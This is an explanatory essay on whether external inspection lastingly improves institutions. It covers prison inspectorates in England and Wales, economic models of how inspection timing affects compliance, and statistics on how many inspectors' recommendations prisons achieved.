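# Does external inspection lastingly improve how institutions behave?

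## What external inspection is and how its effect is measured

In an external inspection, people who do not work for an institution examine it against a standard and produce findings. Governments send inspectors into prisons, hospitals, schools, workplaces and immigration detention centres, and in recent years outside examiners have sought similar access to AI companies. Staff in a closed institution may neglect or mistreat the people inside when nobody is watching. Inspection is meant to make that harder by having outsiders visit, record what they see and return later.

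Researchers were slow to ask whether external inspection lastingly improves how institutions behave. In the *Introduction* to their 2016 book on torture prevention, Carver and Handley observed that treaties had obliged states to adopt preventive measures based on common sense and on practices that seemed to work, but that nobody had systematically tested these measures. Part of the difficulty is that success can mean several things. Staff may behave well for a week and then stop, or managers may carry out every recommendation and leave the people in their care no safer. Detention is a good setting in which to distinguish these meanings, because detainees cannot leave and few outsiders see how staff treat them.

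### Inspection, audit, monitoring and complaints handling

An inspection is an occasional visit by a team that judges the whole institution, reports and leaves. The standard example in custody is a visit by HM Inspectorate of Prisons, which examines prisons in England and Wales. Under its *Inspection framework* (2025), visits are normally unannounced, with the prison given no more than 30 minutes' notice. The inspection begins with two days of checks and a confidential survey of randomly chosen prisoners. The following week, a larger team with its own keys watches daily life, makes a night visit, talks to prisoners in private and reads the records.

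An audit is narrower than an inspection because it checks only whether staff follow a set of procedures. An organisation can also audit itself, as the prison service in England and Wales does with its security audit, which rates each prison from 1 to 4 on how far staff keep to effective security procedures. Because the auditors belong to the service, this is not external inspection, however strict it is. The result also depends heavily on which procedures are checked. In the Ministry of Justice's *Security audit* data, 101 of 118 prisons (85.6%) held one of the top two ratings. In its *Risk management audit* data, which cover the service's separate audit of how prisons manage the risks of violence and self-harm, the share was 53.3%.

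Continuous monitoring replaces occasional visits with a nearly constant presence. Every prison in England and Wales has an Independent Monitoring Board of volunteers from the local community. The boards have access to the records and must visit frequently, tell ministers immediately of any abuse and write an annual report (Independent Monitoring Boards, *National IMB priorities*). Members made 37,870 visits in 2025, or more than a hundred a day (The Justice Gap, *Prisoners across England and Wales living in ‘inhumane conditions’*, 2026). According to Inside Time's *Prison watchdog merger spells the end for Independent Monitoring Boards* (2026), the government intends to merge the boards and the Inspectorate into a single body but has not yet scheduled the legislation.

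Complaints handling starts with one person's grievance and ends in a decision about it. In England and Wales, the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman handles complaints from prisoners who could not resolve them with the prison. HM Inspectorate of Prisons may treat a grievance as evidence about the whole prison, but it deliberately does not pursue cases on prisoners' behalf. The monitoring boards fall between the two, because they monitor prisons but must also hear complaints and requests. Inside Time reported that when the boards' national chair tried to stop members pursuing individual complaints, some board chairs fiercely opposed the plan.

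### The main custodial bodies

HM Inspectorate of Prisons scores each prison from 1 (poor) to 4 (good) on four tests: safety, respect, purposeful activity and preparation for release. It publishes its reports, and the prison should answer with an action plan. In its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), the Inspectorate describes its job as drawing attention to what needs to change and adds that "we cannot enforce it". Its strongest tool is the Urgent Notification, a letter to the Secretary of State for Justice that becomes public at least 24 hours later and that the minister must answer publicly within 28 days. The Inspectorate issued four in 2025–26.

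The United Nations' *Convention against Torture (Optional Protocol)* aims to establish a system of regular visits to places of detention by independent international and national bodies. States that join must set up or designate the national bodies, called national preventive mechanisms. These bodies may enter any place of detention and privately interview anyone they choose, and the state must examine and discuss their recommendations. HM Inspectorate of Prisons coordinates the 21 bodies that the United Kingdom has designated.

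The Council of Europe's torture prevention committee, the CPT, works across the Council's member states. Its members include lawyers, doctors and specialists in prison or police matters. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the CPT makes about 18 visits a year, with a periodic visit to each country roughly every four years. If audit access covers everything an outside examiner may see, test, ask and publish, the CPT's access is lopsided. Its delegations can move without restriction through any place of detention and talk to anyone in private, but their report stays confidential until the government concerned asks for publication.

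### How a visit could change conduct

Fear of sanctions is the most familiar way that inspection could change behaviour. A sanction is a penalty that follows a bad finding, such as a fine, a closure or the loss of a contract. None of the three bodies can impose penalties of that kind, but other organisations can still penalise bad findings. The prison service, HMPPS, uses the Inspectorate's scores in its own rating of each prison, as HMPPS's *Annual Prison Performance Ratings Guide 2023/24* shows, so a bad inspection counts against a governor with their employer. If inspection works through fear, good conduct should last only as long as staff expect another visit and expect it to have consequences, so the timing of visits is important.

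Publicity affects reputation, and it puts pressure on ministers as much as governors. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Framework Document* (2025), the Chief Inspector issues a press notice or release with every report. The CPT has much less publicity to use, although most states do publish its reports. By March 2025 the CPT (2025) had carried out 538 visits and published 485 reports. Russia was the major exception. When it announced it was leaving the convention, the CPT (2025) counted 30 visits there between 1998 and 2021 and only four published reports. If a government will not cooperate, the committee can make a public statement without its consent, but it has rarely done so. In its *Greece* announcement, the committee counted its statement there as only the sixth since its creation in 1989.

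Inspection can also improve a prison by giving its leaders new information. A governor may not know what happens on a wing at night, or that prisoners feel less safe than those in similar prisons. Inspectors learn the first by visiting at night and the second by surveying prisoners and comparing the answers with those from other prisons and from the last inspection. Improvement that comes from new information doesn't depend on fear and could well outlast the visit, provided that ignorance was the problem. Ignorance is very unlikely to have been the problem at Swaleside prison, where leaders had the Inspectorate's 2023 list of concerns. In 2025 HM Inspectorate of Prisons found that they had fully addressed none of them.

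Inspection can also strengthen the position of staff who already want change. A deputy governor who has argued for years against long lock-up, for example, can then cite a published finding. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Reforming prisons* stresses that an inspectorate that cannot require change or close a failing prison depends on the will, and to some extent the ability, of others to reform. A study that found large effects in willing prisons and none elsewhere would fit this account, but it would also suggest that inspection may not improve the worst prisons.

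The last way inspection can change an institution is through whoever controls its budget. The Chief Inspector complained in his 2026 report that governors need permission from senior officials to spend more than £500 on a single item. Lincoln prison had waited seven years for new boilers while spending heavily on hired equipment. Neither shame nor insight at Lincoln would have got the boilers replaced. This is one reason an Urgent Notification goes to the minister.

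### Four outcomes

Conduct is simplest to observe during the visit itself. The presence effect is the change in conduct while inspectors are on site or staff know they are coming, and the residual effect is whatever part of that change remains after the inspectors leave. The presence effect is easy to produce, but governments fund inspections for the residual effect, which inspectors by definition see little of. Even when a prison gets only 30 minutes' warning, staff have known about the inspection for days by the time the full team arrives in the second week.

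Whether the institution does what inspectors recommended is a separate question. It has accepted a recommendation when it agrees to it, and achieved it when inspectors later find it done. If they find the same failing again, that is a repeat finding. Many such counts exist, and they depend on what inspectors accept as proof. The Inspectorate makes about 15 to 20 follow-up reviews a year, which are shorter return visits that check only progress on earlier findings. Each lasts two and a half days, and the prison knows the date in advance. Inspectors may record "reasonable progress" based on better systems and processes, without evidence that outcomes for prisoners have improved. Only the top judgement, "good progress", requires a clear improvement in outcomes. This leaves room for ritual compliance, in which managers produce the paperwork inspectors look for without changing the underlying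 practice.

The most important outcome is harm to people in the institution: assaults, self-harm, deaths and ill-treatment by staff. This outcome also has the most causes besides inspection. Inspection can lead to harm too, when staff punish a prisoner for talking to inspectors. The Inspectorate has a protocol for such reprisals.

These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a prison receives ten recommendations. Within a year, managers achieve eight of them, including repairing the showers and rewriting policies, but not the two on drugs and night staffing, and assaults rise. Real findings are often mixed in a similar way. In Romania, the CPT (2026) found that police officers were treating people better but conditions in police detention remained poor. At a juvenile institution in Kruševac, Serbia, it noted better material conditions and fewer recorded uses of force since 2023,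 but the culture was still excessively punitive. The Independent Monitoring Boards have a presence that no inspectorate can match, and they reported in *A system stuck in decline* (2026) that they had repeatedly raised many of their most serious concerns over the past decade.

### Traps in the measurement

Inspectors visit bad institutions more often. The Inspectorate visits every prison at least once every five years and most every two or three, but it schedules by risk and may go sooner to a prison with poor scores or worrying intelligence. It also chooses sites for follow-up reviews partly because they scored 1. Anyone who simply compares heavily and lightly inspected prisons will therefore find worse conditions in the heavily inspected ones, and could wrongly conclude that inspection makes prisons worse.

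Inspectors also find more when they look harder. In immigration removal centres they stay three weeks and offer every detained person a confidential interview, with an interpreter where necessary. In prisons they survey a sample and speak to others during the visit. They could therefore easily record more allegations per head in a removal centre than in a prison that treats people no better. Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because recorded ill-treatment can rise while actual ill-treatment falls if a visit persuades prisoners that someone will read their complaints.

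A prison's rating can also change because the standards change, even if nothing in the prison does. In 2021/22 the prison service removed random drug testing from its ratings because testing had not returned to the level needed for reliable estimates (HMPPS, *Annual Prison Performance Ratings 2021/22 guide*). This removed a measure that would have counted against prisons with widespread drug use. A year later the service assessed prisons on 17 outcome-focused measures, which HMPPS's *Annual Prison Performance Ratings Guide 2022/23* lists by theme.

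The remaining trap is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad score to be followed by a better one by chance alone. A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 prisons all have a true quality of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Inspections measure quality imperfectly, because the survey happens to reach some prisoners and not others, a fight may break out in inspection week or the week after, and some teams mark harder than others. Suppose, then, that each score is 50 plus a random error, drawn afresh at every visit from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two scores in three fall between 40 and 60. The prisons are sorted by their first score, nothing about them is changed, and they are all inspected again.

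| Group, by first score | Expected average, first visit | Expected average, second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ten | 33 | 50 |
| Middle eighty | 50 | 50 |
| Best ten | 67 | 50 |

The worst ten prisons "improve" by 17 points, and on average nine or ten of them score higher the second time, because they were unlucky the first time and their luck then returned to normal. If a minister had ordered special inspections of those ten between the two scores, people would have credited the inspections with the gain. Even if the inspections had lowered each prison's true quality by 5 points, the minister could still have announced a gain of 12.

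Real prisons do differ in quality, so regression to the mean is smaller but still present. If *r* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences, the expected second score is the overall average plus *r* times the distance of the first score from that average. In the example, *r* is zero, so the expected second score is the average. If *r* is one half, a prison that scored 30 against an average of 50 would be expected to score about 40 next time, even if it were run the same way. The four-point scale also has a lowest score, which Swaleside received on all four tests in 2025, so its next scores cannot be lower.

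In its 2026 press release *Amber Rudd to lead review into safety and security of prisons*, the Ministry of Justice pointed out that 14 of the 21 inspection reports published that year recorded better scores than the previous inspection. If each prison were equally likely to go up or down, 14 or more would rise about 9% of the time, so luck is a possible explanation, though not the likeliest. Some prisons will have kept the same score, which makes 14 rises less likely to be luck. But under risk-based scheduling, inspectors return sooner to prisons that scored badly last time, and those prisons' scores tend to rise by chance.

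Reduced crowding, as well as luck or inspection, could explain why prisons' scores improve. When HM Inspectorate of Prisons reported improved scores, it also noted that the prison population had fallen substantially after changes to sentencing policy. Inside Time's *Prison Service annual 'league table' claims improvement across the estate* credited an earlier rise in the service's ratings to an emergency release scheme that eased crowding. The gains may be real but owe little to inspectors. Testing this would require a group of prisons that scored just as badly at the same time, faced the same crowding and were not inspected. No such group lasts long in England and Wales, because the Inspectorate visits every prison within five years and may visit the worst ones soonest.

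## What models predict about the timing of inspections

Two inspectorates with the same budget can have different effects on how institutions behave, depending on how they time their visits. An inspector can announce the date, come at random, or leave an institution alone for a while after each visit. Economists have modelled how each schedule should affect an institution that behaves well only when doing so is in its interest. Few people run a prison or a hospital purely out of self-interest, but the models show how much fear of a penalty could achieve by itself.

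### The deterrence condition

An institution of this kind complies in a given week if

*p* × *F* ≥ *S*

where *S* is what neglect saves that week, *p* is the chance that an inspector comes and catches it, and *F* is the cost of the penalty. Suppose that a contractor who runs a detention centre saves £1,000 a week by leaving the night shifts short of staff. There is a 1 in 52 chance of a visit every week, however recent the last one was, and an inspector who comes in a short-staffed week always imposes the penalty. If the penalty is £60,000, a week of neglect costs the contractor £1,154 on average and saves only £1,000, so the centre has enough night staff all year. If the penalty is £30,000, the expected cost is £577 and the centre is short of staff every week. The contractor's behaviour switches at £52,000.

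With the lower penalty, the inspector would find neglect on every visit and collect about £30,000 a year, but the contractor would still be £22,000 a year better off than if it had complied. Anyone who judged the inspector by the number of findings would wrongly conclude that the inspections were working.

More frequent visits can make up for a smaller penalty, and a larger penalty can make up for less frequent visits. If a prison expected an unpredictable visit every two and a half years on average, which is about the usual interval in England and Wales, the weekly chance of a visit would be about 1 in 130. To deter neglect, the penalty for a bad finding would then have to equal 130 weeks of whatever neglect saves, or 260 weeks if inspectors caught the neglect on only half their visits. In theory, a government could inspect very rarely if it made the penalty large enough. Varas, Marinovic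 and Skrzypacz (2020) point out in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that the design of monitoring becomes trivial when fines are unlimited. In practice, a very large fine could bankrupt the contractor, and a minister who closes a prison has to find somewhere else for the prisoners.

### One visit a year on three timetables

The contractor's response also depends on what it knows about the inspection date. In each row of this table, the inspector visits once a year on average, so the timetables cost the same.

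| Timetable | Compliant weeks a year, penalty £60,000 | Compliant weeks a year, penalty £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 52 chance every week | 52 | 0 |
| Visit announced for a known week | 1 | 1 |
| 26 quiet weeks after each visit, then a 1 in 26 chance every week | about 26 | about 26 |

An announced visit produces one week of good behaviour at either penalty. Announcing the visit wastes most of the threat, because a £60,000 penalty is far more than is needed to deter a saving of £1,000.

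Under the last timetable, the contractor knows it has 26 weeks without a visit and neglects the night shifts throughout them. After that, the expected weekly penalty is £2,308 if the full penalty is £60,000 and £1,154 if it is £30,000, so the contractor complies until the inspector comes. At £60,000, the quiet weeks lose half a year of good conduct that spreading the risk evenly would have secured at the same cost. At £30,000, spreading the risk evenly would not have secured the half year of good conduct that this timetable produces. The best arrangement at £30,000 is 22 quiet weeks followed by a 1 in 30 chance of a visit each week, which makes the expected weekly penalty exactly £1,000 and produces 30 good weeks a year.

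Police use bursts of enforcement in a similar way. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that intermittent periods of intense surveillance can be part of a police force's best strategy, and found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

Inspectors can also unintentionally reveal when they won't visit. If they promise one surprise visit per calendar year, an institution they inspect in February knows they won't return before January.

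### When inspectors are too few to deter everyone

The line between the two penalties is one that Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, drew in general form, using speeding drivers as his model for exams. In the working-paper version, Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), there are *Z* miles of road and *G* police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine *K* if caught. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers speed everywhere when *KG/Z* is less than *V* and nowhere when it is more. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on the *G* patrolled miles, provided that *K* exceeds *V*, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

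*KG/Z* < *V* < *K*

In a simple model, a detention centre is inspected in one of the 52 weeks of the year and gains £1,000 from each week in which it breaks the rules. If the penalty for being caught is £30,000 and the inspection is random, the expected penalty is £577 a week. That is less than the gain, so the centre breaks the rules all year. An announced inspection does better, because the centre obeys the rules that week to avoid the £30,000 penalty. If the penalty is £60,000, the expected penalty under random inspection rises to about £1,154 a week, so the centre obeys the rules all year and a secret date does better.

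Lazear also considered arrangements between full secrecy and full disclosure, in which the police name a stretch of road and patrol it unpredictably. His example was the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the 4 July weekend of 2004 that it would check for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Inspectors could similarly announce the subject of a visit but not its date, for example by telling every prison that they will look at suicide prevention at some point this year.

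When Lazear let the burden of compliance vary, he found that predictable tests work better where compliance is burdensome or motivation is weak, and unpredictable tests work better where compliance is easy or people would mostly do the right thing anyway. This suggests that the worst institutions need to know exactly what inspectors will check, since otherwise they will risk being caught and comply with nothing. Inspectors could then expect compliance on the announced items but not on the rest. That might be tolerable for spelling tests, but in a detention centre the unannounced items could include the ones that keep people alive. Lazear proposes putting the checks where a lapse does the most damage, as a police force might patrol the most congested roads.

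### When conditions outlast the week

In the detention centre example, a short-staffed night matters to the contractor only if the inspector comes that week. Much of what inspectors examine lasts longer. A nurse trained in January is still trained in June, and a leaking roof will still be leaking when the inspector visits unless someone repairs it.

Varas and colleagues built this persistence into their model. A firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, and the more effort the firm makes, the likelier it is that a change will be for the better. Nobody outside can see the effort. The firm's income depends on its reputation, meaning what the public believes about its quality, and each inspection makes the true quality public. There are no fines. Effort today pays only if its results survive until the next visit, so the firm keeps working if, at every moment,

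average of exp[−(*d* + *s*)*T*] ≥ *k*(*d* + *s*)/*s*

Here *T* is the time until the next visit, *d* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *s* is how fast quality changes, and *k* is the cost of effort. The left-hand side shrinks as the next visit moves further away.

One of the paper's illustrations sets *d* at 0.1, *s* at 1 and *k* at 0.2, which makes the right-hand side 0.22. If the unit of time is a year, a firm that stops trying keeps its high quality for a year on average. Inspectors who come on fixed dates must then return about every 16 months to keep the firm working, while inspectors who come at random, with the same chance every day, can leave an average of 39 months between visits. Fixed dates require more frequent visits because the firm has least reason to work just after a visit, when the next one is furthest off. The interval must be short enough to keep the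 firm working even then, so by the last months the firm has far more reason to work than it needs.

This is the strongest theoretical case for surprise inspections, but it assumes that the inspector wants only to make the firm put in effort. A regulator may also want information, for example to steer children towards better schools. There is little new to learn just after a visit, so a regulator that mainly wants information does best with regular dates. Where both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues found that the best policy often starts with a quiet period, with no inspections. The regulator then inspects some firms as soon as the period ends and the rest at random times afterwards. In the model, the quiet period does no harm because it is short enough that an inspection at the end could still detect slacking on the first day. The 26 quiet weeks at the detention centre did harm because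 short-staffed nights left no evidence for an inspector to find.

Varas and colleagues also found that expensive visits favour random timing, while Lazear found that scarce police should announce where they are. The results differ because the researchers had different goals. Lazear took the number of police as given and asked how to deter as much speeding as possible, accepting that some drivers would speed anyway. Varas and colleagues looked for the best schedule among those that secure full effort at all times. An inspectorate that cannot afford enough visits to deter everyone is in Lazear's position, and if it used the random schedule with too few visits, it might get no compliance at all.

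### What inspectors can see of the past

Surprise also matters less if inspectors can reconstruct what happened before they arrived. Ball and Knoepfle studied this case in *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies*, according to *Midterm Review*, 2026). In their model, an employer hires someone for a project that can end in a breakthrough, which only work can produce, or a breakdown, which only neglect can cause. The employer ends the project if an inspection reveals past neglect. If inspections always detect past neglect and there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns, fixed and random dates do equally well. Random timing did better in earlier models because of the assumption that inspectors see only present conduct, or that past neglect does not affect today's incentive to work.

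Ball and Knoepfle found that fixed inspection dates suit work that aims at discovery, while random inspections are best for work that consists of preventing disasters. A researcher who shirks delays her breakthrough and stays in the job longer, so she will probably still be there for a review on a fixed date. An honest researcher may have finished by then, which saves the employer the cost of the review. A guard who neglects a nuclear plant may lose his job to an accident before an inspection that is a year away, so that inspection hardly worries him. He has more to fear from a visit that could come tomorrow. The chance of a visit has to stay constant, because a guard who knew that none was coming soon would stop working.

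Running a prison is mostly work of the second kind, since staff are there to prevent deaths, escapes and violence. But the match is only rough, because a death in custody rarely closes the prison, though it may end the governor's career there.

Ball and Knoepfle added two refinements that matter for custody. First, if neglect only sometimes leaves evidence, a second visit soon after the first will probably give the same result, so inspectors should space their visits out. That can make fixed dates best even for preventive work, unless neglect sharply raises the risk of a breakdown. Second, if evidence disappears quickly once people start behaving well, staff can prepare just before a scheduled inspection, and random dates become best again. By this reasoning, inspectors should make surprise visits to check conditions that staff can fix in a morning, such as dirty cells. Surprise matters less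 for a year's records of the use of force, or for what prisoners say in confidence about their treatment over many months, as long as staff have not tampered with the records or frightened the prisoners.

Inspectors can also learn from the institution itself. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an institution that can report its own failures. The best schedule in the model is regular inspections, which the inspector suspends while the institution admits to a problem. Some proposals for AI companies depend on similar disclosure. One option in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) is a review triggered by a material change in risk, but the developer would have to tell the evaluators about the change, and the two sides might disagree about whether it warranted a new review. Another option is the unannounced spot check, because a developer with notice could curate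 documents or influence what its staff do.

### What the models leave out

Ball and Knoepfle assume that the inspector will keep to the schedule, as do Varas and colleagues. Governments sometimes prevent this. Varas and colleagues mention that Rhode Island abolished its school reviews after 12 years because of budget cuts. In the models, if the visits stop, institutions lose their reason to comply and go back to whatever takes the least effort. The last inspection then has no lasting effect, except on conditions that take time to decay. Researchers can check whether real staff relapse like this by comparing days with and without inspectors.

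That prediction would not hold if institutions learned from inspections, because a governor who acts on new information may not need another visit. In the models, institutions already know how to comply and choose whether to do so, so an inspector has nothing to teach them. Information does have value in the model by Varas and colleagues, but only to the regulator.

Shame fits the models better, though not completely. Lazear allowed for teachers who would teach some of the material without any penalty, and Varas and colleagues showed that a firm that cares about its quality needs less inspection. Public embarrassment can also count as part of the penalty *F*. But *F* stays the same from one visit to the next, whereas a fifth damning report could cause less shame than the first, particularly if the earlier four had no consequences.

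The models also treat the institution as one person who does the work, keeps the savings and pays the penalty. In a prison these may be three different people. If officers on the night shift save themselves effort and the governor takes the blame for a bad score, even a penalty of £60,000 doesn't change the officers' incentives. It only gives the governor a reason to check on them, and those checks must meet the same condition, with their own odds and penalties. If the governor rarely visits the wings at night, even a perfect inspection timetable could have no effect on the night shift.

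Some institutions cannot comply, however large the penalty. The condition *p* × *F* ≥ *S* assumes that the contractor could spend the £1,000 a week but chooses not to. A prison that has no applicants for its night shifts, or whose governor needs a senior official's permission to replace a broken boiler, would fail under any inspection timetable. Raising *F* would only punish it more, and if the penalty were a fine, the money might come out of the budget for the staff it lacks.

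## Counts of how many custodial recommendations are carried out

Prison inspectors in England and Wales cannot punish a governor who ignores them, so the deterrence models would predict little compliance with their recommendations. Part of that prediction is easy to check, because inspectors who return can record what the prison has done about each point in their last report. HM Inspectorate of Prisons made such counts for every year from 2013–14 to 2019–20. The counts measure whether prisons did what inspectors asked, which may or may not have made prisoners safer.

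### The cycle between inspections

HMPPS's *HMP & YOI Brinsford Action plan* (2026) states that the action plan answering each inspection report must be "robust and timely", with specific, measurable steps. The prison service submitted the Brinsford plan three days after the report was published. At Forest Bank, inspectors left on 20 December 2024, and the report and HMPPS's *Forest Bank action plan 2025* (2025) are both dated 24 March 2025. Officials must have written that plan before the findings were published, so they were not reacting to headlines, though they may have expected some.

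Follow-up to an inspection can stall at the action plan stage. The Home Office had agreed to send an action plan within three months of each report on immigration detention. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2017–18* (2018), some plans from as far back as December 2016 were still missing. The Chief Inspector complained to the immigration minister in November 2017 and received an apology from the next minister in February 2018. By May, only one of the missing plans had arrived.

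At the next full inspection, usually two or three years later, inspectors mark each earlier recommendation as achieved, partly achieved or not achieved. Until then, the prison service is mostly responsible for checking its own progress. At Liverpool, inspectors found that the prison had achieved 22 of their 89 earlier recommendations. At a House of Commons Justice Committee hearing in January 2018, it emerged that the service had seriously overestimated the prison's progress.

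### Accepted and achieved

HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2019–20* (2020) has the results for five years.

| Year | Achieved | Partly achieved | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| 2016–17 | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| 2017–18 | 37% | 16% | 48% |
| 2018–19 | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| 2019–20 | 47% | 8% | 45% |

For 2013–14 and 2014–15 the Inspectorate published a chart without figures. The Chief Inspector described 2016–17 as the first year in which prisons left more recommendations undone than they achieved, so they must have achieved at least as many as they left undone in those two earlier years.

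The prison service agrees to far more recommendations than this. The action plans that the Inspectorate received in 2017–18 covered 2,014 recommendations. The service accepted 81% in full and 15% partly, in principle or subject to resources, and rejected 4%. The shares were the same in 2019–20, when the plans covered 1,340 recommendations.

The service probably accepted at least a quarter of inspectors' recommendations in full and then did not carry them out. This is an estimate because the 81% accepted in 2017–18 were new recommendations, while the 37% that inspectors marked as achieved that year came from the previous round of inspections. If the service had also accepted 81% of the earlier batch in full, the 19% it rejected or only partly accepted would make up at most 19 of the 48 percentage points not achieved. At least 29 points would then be recommendations it had accepted in full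 and not carried out. The same calculation for 2019–20 gives 26 points.

Officials lose nothing by accepting a recommendation, since nobody will check for a year or more. Independent Monitoring Boards have a similar problem. In the Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026), the campaign group's chief executive, Pia Sinha, complained that ministers and the prison service had too often "noted and ignored" the boards' warnings, though she didn't give a count.

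Whether prisons improved over the five years depends on how one counts partly achieved recommendations, the middle column of the table. Their share fell from 21% to 8%, while the share achieved rose by 6 points and the share not achieved rose by 7. If a partly achieved recommendation counts as half, prisons scored 51.5% in 2015–16, 45% in 2017–18 and 51% in 2019–20. Prisons may have left fewer jobs half finished, or inspectors may have become less willing to rate recommendations as partly achieved.

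### Which recommendations prisons carried out

Inspectors marked the most important recommendations as "main" ones, and prisons achieved a smaller share of these than of the others. In 2017–18 prisons had achieved 24% of their 181 main recommendations and 37% of the rest. In 2019–20 they had achieved only 24% of the main recommendations on purposeful activity, which covers work, education and time out of cell. The main recommendations were presumably harder, and some would have needed money or staff that a governor did not control.

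The share of recommendations achieved also varied by type of prison. In 2017–18, open prisons, which hold prisoners the service trusts with little security, had achieved 47%. Local prisons, which take people from the courts, had achieved 32%, and prisons for young adults 24%. Individual prisons varied much more. Grendon, a therapeutic prison, had achieved 27 of 39 (69%) and Swansea 8 of 57 (14%).

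The Inspectorate also visits police cells, immigration centres and military custody, as well as some prisons in other jurisdictions that invite it. In 2017–18, inspectors found that these places had achieved 204 of 570 recommendations, or 36%, the same rate as prisons in England and Wales by the count in that year's appendix. Jersey's prison had achieved 24 of 64, and Magilligan in Northern Ireland 28 of 66. The armed forces' main detention centre had achieved a much higher share, 17 of 24.

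The Home Office, police forces and several separate prison services all carried out about a third of recommendations, so the low figure is unlikely to be wholly the fault of HMPPS. These bodies had little in common except the Inspectorate. Inspectors may have asked for too much, or for things that staff on site could not deliver. Institutions may also carry out only about a third of recommendations when nobody can compel them. The counts cannot separate these explanations, because the same inspectors, with the same lack of power, inspected all of these places.

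Every recommendation also counts equally, so a repaired shower counts as much as a safer system for prisoners at risk of suicide. A prison with 60 recommendations could raise the share it has completed by carrying out the easy ones.

HM Inspectorate of Prisons stopped making recommendations in prison reports in May 2022. Its *Reporting inspection findings* explained that reports would instead set out up to 15 key concerns, three to six of them priorities, in place of the usual 30 to 35 recommendations. Inspectors and the institutions they visited had said that a list of 30 or more made it hard to know where to start. Contract managers, who hold private operators to their agreements, worried that it would be harder to hold prisons to account for poor performance without recommendations.

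The Inspectorate now publishes the numbers of concerns accepted and addressed on its website, but these can't be joined to the old series, which counted recommendations. A recommendation told the governor what to do, so a governor could do it and leave the problem in place. A concern describes the problem and lets the governor choose the remedy, so it should be harder to mark as addressed while the problem remains. HM Inspectorate of Prisons reported in 2026 that less than 60% of its earlier concerns about the court cells in London's magistrates' courts had been even partly addressed. That is close to the 55% of recommendations that prisons had achieved or partly achieved in 2019–20, but it could represent more improvement or less.

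### Do prisons that achieve more get better?

HM Inspectorate of Prisons found, in its reports on men's prisons published in 2017–18, that 49% of earlier safety recommendations had not been achieved. The share was 48% for all recommendations across all prisons, so prisons do not seem to have given safety any priority. Of the 39 men's prisons, 14 had become less safe since their last inspection and nine had become safer.

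Peter Clarke, then Chief Inspector, argued that prisons which take recommendations seriously will maintain their performance or improve, and that the others will deteriorate. As evidence he published a chart for each of the four tests, covering the adult prisons inspected that year. The charts grouped prisons by how much their score had changed since the previous inspection and gave the average share of recommendations each group had achieved. Clarke saw a clear correlation on all four tests.

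According to a footnote to the charts, inspectors judged at the same inspection whether a prison had carried out their recommendations and what scores it deserved. The charts therefore don't show that prisons carry out the recommendations first and score better later. For example, inspectors decided in the same fortnight, and partly from the same evidence, whether a prison had done what they asked about violence and whether it deserved a higher score for safety. A prison that had reduced violence could get credit for it twice, and a team that was impressed by a prison might also have been more generous on both judgements.

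Even if inspectors had judged progress on recommendations separately from the scores, good management could improve both. A capable governor who fills vacancies, gets prisoners to work on time and reads the inspection report would probably achieve many recommendations and raise the scores. The scores might have risen just as much if the governor had never seen the report. More money or fewer prisoners could also improve both. So could luck, since a fault that inspectors found in an unusually bad week may have gone by the next visit without anyone acting on the recommendation.

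The appendices to Clarke's report give the four scores and the number of recommendations achieved for each of the 14 local prisons, which allows a rough check on whether the association exists. Each prison's scores add up to between 4 and 16.

| Total score | Local prisons | Average share of recommendations achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | 3 | 43% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 33% |
| 6 or 7 | 4 | 26% |

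The correlation between the total score and the share achieved is about 0.6, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. This comparison uses the scores themselves, while Clarke used changes in them, but it supports the same conclusion.

The pattern is much weaker for safety alone. The four local prisons with the lowest safety score had achieved an average of 33% of their recommendations, compared with 29% for the seven prisons one grade above them. Leeds had achieved 46%, the second-highest share of the 14, but still received the lowest safety score. With so few prisons, one or two unusual cases can change the averages. These figures therefore don't refute Clarke, but they do make "will improve" too strong.

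He linked the failure to implement recommendations directly to very poor outcomes at Wormwood Scrubs and Nottingham, which had both just received the lowest safety score for the third time running. Nottingham had achieved two of its 12 safety recommendations. Wormwood Scrubs fits his claim less well, because it had achieved nine of 21 (43%), a higher share than the average prison managed across all its recommendations, and still got the same score as Nottingham.

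Clarke also answered critics who said the recommendations were too aspirational for prisons to carry out, pointing to wide differences in performance between comparable prisons. Among local prisons, the share of recommendations achieved ranged from 14% at Swansea to 52% at Altcourse. This partly supports his argument, since some prisons could do much more than others, but it doesn't establish that Swansea could have matched Altcourse with the staff and buildings it had.

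He softened the claim in HM Inspectorate of Prisons' 2020 report, which said only that outcomes tend to be better where prisons have tried to implement recommendations. His best example was Hatfield, which had achieved 24 of 29 recommendations and received the top score on every test. Hewell, which had achieved 14 of 57, had got worse. But Hatfield is an open prison, and two of the other three open prisons inspected that year also got top scores on all or nearly all the tests.

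A better test would compare results within each prison. If carrying out recommendations causes the improvement, a prison that acts on those about safety but neglects those about education should become safer without its education improving. If good management is the whole cause, both should improve together. Researchers could also test whether the share of recommendations achieved at one inspection predicts the change in scores at the next, which would at least put the supposed cause before the effect. Until someone does this, a high share of achieved recommendations is best read as a sign that a prison is well run, though inspectors may have helped to make it so.

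### Return visits on a known date

The hearing on Liverpool led the Justice Committee to suggest funding the Inspectorate to go back and check. This resulted in short, pre-announced follow-up reviews, formally called independent reviews of progress. Inspectors grade each finding they check as no meaningful progress, insufficient progress, reasonable progress or good progress.

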